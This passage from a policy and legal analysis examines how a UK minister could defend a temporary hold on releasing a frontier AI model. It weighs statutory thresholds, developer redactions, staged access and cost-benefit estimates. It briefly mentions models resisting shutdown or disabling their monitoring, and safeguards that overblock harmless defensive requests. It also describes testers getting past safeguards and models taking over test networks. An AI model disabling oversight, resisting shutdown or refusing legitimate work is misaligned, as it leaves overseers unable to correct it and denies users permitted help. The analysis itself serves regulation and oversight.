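| Biology trials | Large benefit on a computer, unclear benefit in a laboratory | Newer models and more skilled users | Nothing |

OpenAI's refusal figures come closest to evidence that a hold would have an effect, because they suggest that developers can improve safeguards substantially if they work on them. But the figures do not show how much of that improvement could be made in 60 days, and OpenAI made it without a legal order.

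AISI could get better evidence from Zero Energy, a network it already has, which ran without the latest security updates. If AISI installed the updates and the models then failed, it would have direct evidence that giving operators time to update their systems can stop this kind of attack. If the models still succeeded in every run, the case for waiting would be weaker. AISI could also ask hospitals and power companies how long the updates would take them, which they could answer without any knowledge of AI.

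### Evidence that the developer holds

The developer often has the best evidence, and decides who sees it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing everything would not necessarily have settled the argument.

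Redaction on this scale is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that it left out nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted an omission.

A developer's choice of what to share can mislead even if the developer is honest. Suppose a company runs 20 tests of its safeguards and two go badly. If it gives AISI the 18 good results and withholds the other two as commercially sensitive, every document in the minister's file will be accurate, but together they will overstate how well the safeguards work. The minister's duty of candour doesn't solve this, because the minister can't disclose results the company never shared.

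If the developer went to court, its own duty of candour would apply, and the judge could order it to produce the two bad results. Anthropic redacted a public report because rivals might learn from it. That reason would not justify withholding the same material from a judge, because a confidentiality ring would keep it from rivals. If a developer disobeyed the order, the judge could assume that the results would have hurt its case. Getting documents from an outside evaluator is harder, particularly one based in the United States like METR, which may have promised the developer to keep them secret.

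All this happens after the minister signs the order. On 30 November, Liam Byrne raised the redactions with the Prime Minister and asked whether the AI companies would really follow the government's principles on openness. In Byrne's transcript, the Prime Minister replied that he had been talking to the companies, including Anthropic, and that even they were becoming worried about the lack of guardrails, but he did not say that he had asked to see the redacted text.

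## How much contested evidence would sustain a release hold

A minister who has not seen a developer's worst test results has to defend a hold with the other evidence available. Whether that evidence is enough depends first on the statutory threshold, because a judge who finds that the minister had no power to make the order will not go on to consider proportionality. Parliament has not set a threshold for AI. Other laws show what it could choose, and cases about other products allow a reasoned guess at how a judge would then assess proportionality.

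### Possible wordings for the threshold

Under section 62 of the *Medicines Act 1968*, ministers can ban a medicine if the ban appears to them to be necessary "in the interests of safety". The danger has to be serious only if they want to act at once, without consulting an expert committee. In the dispute over puberty blockers, both sides concentrated on this stricter requirement of a "serious danger to health". If ministers act without consulting the committee, the order must state that the committee has not considered it. The order must also state if they are going against the committee's advice.

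If Parliament copied this for AI, a minister could hold back a model on fairly modest evidence after consulting AISI, but would need more to act without it. If AISI had disagreed, a judge could see that from the order itself. The word "health" would have to change, though, because an attack on a bank's network, unlike one on a hospital's, mostly doesn't endanger health.

Section 13 of the Food Safety Act 1990, which covers emergency control orders, applies if selling a food "involves or may involve imminent risk of injury to health". The word "may" suits laboratory evidence. A developer would argue that the risk is not "imminent", since nobody expects a power station to fail the day after a model is launched. The minister could reply that "imminent" describes the risk, not the injury, and that the risk begins when criminals get access, even if they take six months to use it. That seems the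 better reading, because listeria can take weeks to make someone ill, and it would be strange if ministers had to leave contaminated cheese on sale for that reason. A forecast that AI might one day escape human control would be unlikely to meet the test on either reading.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand access to general-purpose AI models, require developers to reduce risks and fine them. The Commission's *Article 93* page, which gives the wording of the EU AI Act, says the Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation of the model under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which is roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. A general forecast about AI, even by eminent forecasters, would not meet that test because the concern has to come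 from an evaluation of the model.

Oddly, those words do not apply to the harshest measure. The Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model wherever this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer would argue that asking for a withdrawal cannot require less evidence than asking for an improved safeguard. The developer would probably be right, since EU institutions must act proportionately anyway.

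The most demanding wording is in the bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress. Stanciuc's (2026) *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that the leaked draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion of damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds similar figures in other US bills. Test results may not meet the imminence requirement, because a model taking over a simulated network in twelve out of twelve attempts does not by itself show that harm on this scale is about to happen.

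Anthropic has also described the threshold more loosely. In June it wanted governments to be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. After the leak, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the aim was to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino's phrase might suit a UK Act better than the bill's wording, because testers can check both parts of it.

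The table gives a rough judgment of which evidence would meet each threshold, assuming that Parliament adapted the words to cover harm from AI.

| Threshold | Model breaks into a test network with safeguards off | Testers get past the safeguards and the attack still works | Experts forecast loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary "in the interests of safety" | Probably enough | Enough | Possibly, if an expert body recommends a hold |
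| "Serious danger" | Arguable | Probably enough | Probably not enough |
| "May involve imminent risk" | Probably enough | Enough | Probably not enough |
| "Serious and substantiated concern" | Arguable | Probably enough | Not enough without an evaluation of the model |
| Foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | Not enough | Arguable | Not enough |

Records of a model breaking into real systems during tests would strengthen any of these cases, but would rarely be enough alone.

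It also matters who decides whether the evidence is good enough. Both British Acts refer to how things appear to ministers, so a judge would ask whether a reasonable minister could have taken that view. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that under Anthropic's draft the US Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department. The same test results could therefore support a hold in Britain but not in the US, even if both judges agreed on what they showed.

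The draft would require the government to go to court before blocking a model, whereas a British order would normally bind the developer at once and leave the developer to challenge it in court. Cimino defended a meaningful role for the courts because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. Mowshowitz answered that governments need to block a model first and argue the case afterwards, because some AI mistakes would be irreversible.

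Both concerns apply to what happened in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic launched the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government was apparently worried about a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that the only evidence offered was verbal. The government lifted the order 18 days later.

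### The harm and the real aim

Once a minister has met the threshold, a court would almost certainly accept that preventing serious cyberattacks is an important aim. The developer could still object that the evidence concerns a different danger. That objection is easy to make when the file mixes network tests with warnings about loss of control, because a delay that helps hospitals repair their computers does nothing to keep an AI system under control. The minister would do better to defend the hold on the basis of one harm.

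A developer might also claim that the stated aim is not the real one. The German broadcaster DW noted that the June order was the Trump administration's second major action against Anthropic in a few months. A British company that had recently quarrelled with ministers would certainly mention the timing, though that would prove little by itself. The minister would have a good answer if independent testers had reported the danger before the quarrel began.

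### A hold that applies only in Britain

Suppose the minister stops the developer from selling its model in Britain, but the model goes on sale in America on 1 March as planned. A criminal abroad can buy access and use it to attack a British hospital over the internet. A criminal in Leeds can probably do the same by disguising his location. The hospital's security staff, who obey the law, cannot use the model to look for weaknesses. A UK-only hold might therefore restrict defenders more than attackers, which is the developer's best argument when the model can break into networks.

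Britain also has limited power to change what developers do elsewhere. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) argues for a UK regulator for the most advanced AI, but accepts that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's "market-shaping power". In June an American order ended up switching off two models for British customers. A British order would be much less likely to switch off a model in America, because a company can block British accounts more easily than it can check every user's nationality.

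The government's answer depends partly on the harm. If the model gives dangerous medical advice to British patients, stopping its sale in Britain would prevent most of that harm even if Americans could still buy it. A British hold could also work if the developer planned to publish the weights from a laboratory in London, provided the Act covered releases from Britain as well as sales there. A multinational company, however, might respond by publishing them from California.

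For cyberattacks, the minister could argue that even a small reduction counts. A measure is rationally connected to its aim if it contributes to it, so a UK-only hold would probably pass that test. The developer's objection is stronger at the fair balance stage, because under Lord Reed's version of that question the court counts only the harm the measure is likely to prevent. Suppose 100 criminal groups would use the model against British networks, 20 of them are in Britain, and the hold stops half of those 20. The minister can then count the benefit of stopping 10 of the 100 groups, not of preventing every attack the model makes possible.

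If the hold coincided with a delay in America, it might stop 70 of the 100. That could happen without a treaty, because a US executive order in June required officials to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to DW. If a British hold ran during the same month, the model would not be on sale in America either. A 60-day hold would still need a separate justification for the second month.

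The minister could also exempt defenders. The Food Safety Act lets ministers permit particular people, on conditions, to do something that an emergency order prohibits. A similar clause would let hospitals use the model during a hold. In June the US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again four days before it lifted the wider order. Such an exemption would not stop a foreign attacker, but it would address the complaint that the hold denies a defensive tool to the people it is supposed to protect.

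Similar models from rivals raise the same problem as sales abroad, since a hold helps only to the extent that the new model adds to what criminals already have. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes judging a bypass of a model's safeguards partly by "capability gain", or how far it takes the user beyond existing tools. A minister could apply the same measure to a whole model by having AISI run its test on the best rival models. If the new model succeeds in 12 runs out of 12 and a rival already on sale succeeds in 11, a hold may achieve very little. If every rival fails every run, the developer can't use their availability to argue against a hold.

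### Staged access, safeguards and monitoring

The developer would probably offer to sell a few approved customers access to the model first, running it on its own servers with the safeguards on and staff watching for misuse. It would keep the weights private so that it could still switch the model off.

EU law allows offers like this. Before the Commission asks for a measure, its AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. According to the copy of Article 93 on ai-act-law.eu, the developer can offer commitments during these talks, and the Commission may then make them binding. If a UK Act included such a stage, the minister would have to answer the developer's offer, and a judge could read the answer.

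The minister might say that monitoring would be too slow. AISI's network tests suggest that a model can take over a company's systems in about 15 hours, so a developer that reviewed suspicious accounts once a week would find out too late. Criminals could also steal an approved customer's password. If no outsider has tested the safeguards, the minister has only the developer's word that they work. The developer can fix this last problem by letting AISI test the safeguards, and would look unreasonable if it refused.

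The June order gives some idea of how long improvements take. Anthropic reports that before the order ended on day 18, it trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and US government testers examined it. A developer could use this to argue that 60 days is too long. The minister could reply that Anthropic was fixing one known technique, whereas untested safeguards might have several unknown faults. The obvious compromise is a hold that ends as soon as the testers are satisfied, with a maximum of 60 days. A minister who insisted on the full 60 days would have to explain why that compromise would not work.

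Stronger safeguards also have drawbacks. Anthropic's new safeguard blocks more harmless requests, and CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive work. A hospital might lose more from a permanently overcautious model than from waiting a few weeks. Most developers would probably still prefer the safeguard to the delay, so the minister could not easily call the delay less intrusive.

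### Length, cost and lost benefits

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, objected that the draft does not mention the harm from failing to block a model. A British judge assessing fair balance would consider both kinds of harm.

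Suppose a 60-day hold costs the developer £30 million and its British customers £10 million. The minister's experts think there is a 2% chance that releasing the model now would lead to an attack causing £10 billion of damage, so the expected damage is £200 million. If the hold halves the chance of an attack, its expected benefit is £100 million, which exceeds the £40 million cost. If it reduces the chance by a tenth, the expected benefit is £20 million, which is less than the cost.

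No British court would require this calculation, and the 2% would be largely a guess. But the calculation shows why a developer may gain more by questioning the effect of a hold than the danger of its model. If the hold halves the risk, the developer has to bring the 2% estimate below 0.8% before the costs outweigh the benefits. It might be easier to show that a UK-only hold would prevent just a tenth of the attacks.

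The length of a hold matters because its costs may continue after its benefits have stopped. If hospitals finish their repairs on day 45, the last 15 days cost another £10 million and achieve almost nothing. Stopping a model before launch is also usually less disruptive than withdrawing it once customers have started to rely on it.

### Hold A: 60 days after an official test

Suppose AISI finds that a new model can take over a well-defended test network in most runs. The developer says its safeguards will prevent misuse, but gave AISI access too late to test them. The minister orders a 60-day hold.

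This hold would meet most of the British wordings, though not the one in Anthropic's draft. The result would depend mainly on whether a less intrusive measure would have worked. The hold would probably survive if the minister had seriously considered staged access and promised to end the delay once the safeguards passed AISI's tests. The evidence would concern this model, and the developer could have filled the most important gap in it. The judge would be in much the same position as the judges in the cheese case, who upheld a wide ban because nobody could identify the safe cheese in time.

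The hold would be easiest to defend as a ban on publishing the weights and harder to defend as a ban on paid access. If the order dealt with the two separately, a judge might uphold the ban on publication and quash the ban on paid access.

The minister's case would be much stronger if testers got past the safeguards, if hospitals provided a timetable for repairs, or if America delayed the model too. It would be much weaker if skilled testers spent several weeks attacking the safeguards and failed, or if a rival model already on sale did equally well in the same test. The minister could lose on fair balance, even with excellent evidence about the model, if the hold applied only in Britain and made no exception for defenders.

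### Hold B: an indefinite hold based on forecasts

Suppose several leading researchers warn that AI may soon escape human control, and the minister orders a developer not to release its next model until someone has solved the problem. AISI's tests of that model have found nothing unusual.

This hold would probably fail at the start if the threshold required an imminent risk, or a concern based on an evaluation of the model. It might survive a looser threshold, such as "in the interests of safety". The government could then make a serious argument for precaution, which is that if the only conclusive evidence of a loss of control is the loss itself, a court that insists on such evidence prevents the government from ever acting in time.

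That is a good reason to act, but a weaker reason for a release hold, because the company could still run the model on its own computers, where much of the feared danger would arise. The minister could say that sales pay for the development of more powerful models, so a hold would slow their development. This is plausible but indirect, and a power over how companies train and use their models internally would fit the aim better.

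A court applying proportionality would probably quash the hold on fair balance because it has no end date. Newer models replace frontier models within months, so an indefinite hold could destroy nearly all of a model's commercial value. The developer also could not end it, because no single company can prove that the whole problem of control has been solved. If the developer could not rely on a Convention right and the Act did not require proportionality, the hold would be more likely to survive, especially if an expert committee had recommended it, as two committees did with kava. The general warning in AISI's November letter would not be enough for that.

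Records showing that this model had disabled its monitoring or resisted attempts to shut it down would help the minister far more than another forecast. So would a release condition that the developer could meet, regular reviews and similar action abroad. With all of these, the minister could defend a series of temporary holds, each with its own evidence, which is much easier than defending a permanent hold.

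### Hold C: one company while comparable models stay on sale

Suppose the minister learns of a way round one model's safeguards and holds that model back, while two rivals with similar test results remain on sale. The hold would probably fail, as the ban on Bank Mellat did, because it singles out one source of a danger that others share.

The June order shows how both sides might argue. Anthropic tested other models, including some from rival companies, and reported that they could find the same weaknesses that Fable 5 had found in the demonstration that worried the government. If a British judge accepted that evidence, the minister would find it very hard to justify the hold as proportionate.

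But this may be the wrong comparison. Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software weaknesses more effectively than any other model, and Fable 5 was the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Even if the technique had so far produced only harmless results, a government could reasonably worry about what else someone might reach by getting round those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had not exposed any of the stronger abilities, and that the government's own testers thought both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. A judge would want to know how hard those testers had tried to extend the technique, and would give their answer more weight than Anthropic's own comparison.

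A British court would also ask why Anthropic got no warning. The models ran on servers it controlled, so a few hours' notice would probably have done little harm. Anthropic's complaint was about the process and the evidence. It could not have objected to the power itself, since its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous releases.

To make Hold C defensible, the minister could have AISI test all comparable models in the same way. If the restricted model were much better at breaking into networks, or its safeguards were much easier to get past, the minister would have a good reason to treat it differently. The hold might also be easier to defend if the model's developer had refused to let AISI check its safeguards and its rivals had agreed. If the tests found no real difference, the minister would have to lift the hold or restrict the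 other models too.

### The record a minister would need to keep

The minister's file should contain at least the following when the order is signed:

- AISI's full test report, including the number of runs, whether the safeguards were on, and any faults in the test.
- Results from comparable models, or the reason for not testing them.
- A list of what AISI asked the developer for, what it received and when, and what the developer withheld.
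- A description of the harm the hold should reduce, and of how releasing the model would add to it.
- An estimate, however rough, of how much of that harm a British hold could prevent if the model went on sale abroad.
- Answers from network operators about what they need to repair, who will tell them and how long it will take.
- The milder measures that officials considered, including the developer's own offers, with an expert's reasons for rejecting each one.
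- The likely cost to the developer, its customers and people who would use the model for defence.
- The views of experts who disagree, and the minister's reasons for preferring other advice.
- The length of the hold, the dates of any reviews and the results that would end it early.

As in the kava case, the minister has to read this material or a briefing that fairly summarises it. Each document needs a date, so a judge can tell which reasons came before the order and which after the developer sued. If some evidence is too sensitive to show the developer, officials should prepare a version that the developer's engineers can still check for mistakes.

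Officials could collect most of this in a week or two, particularly the answers from the developer and the network operators. If the release is a day away, the minister could order a two-week hold, record what is missing and, when the answers arrive, decide whether to extend the hold.
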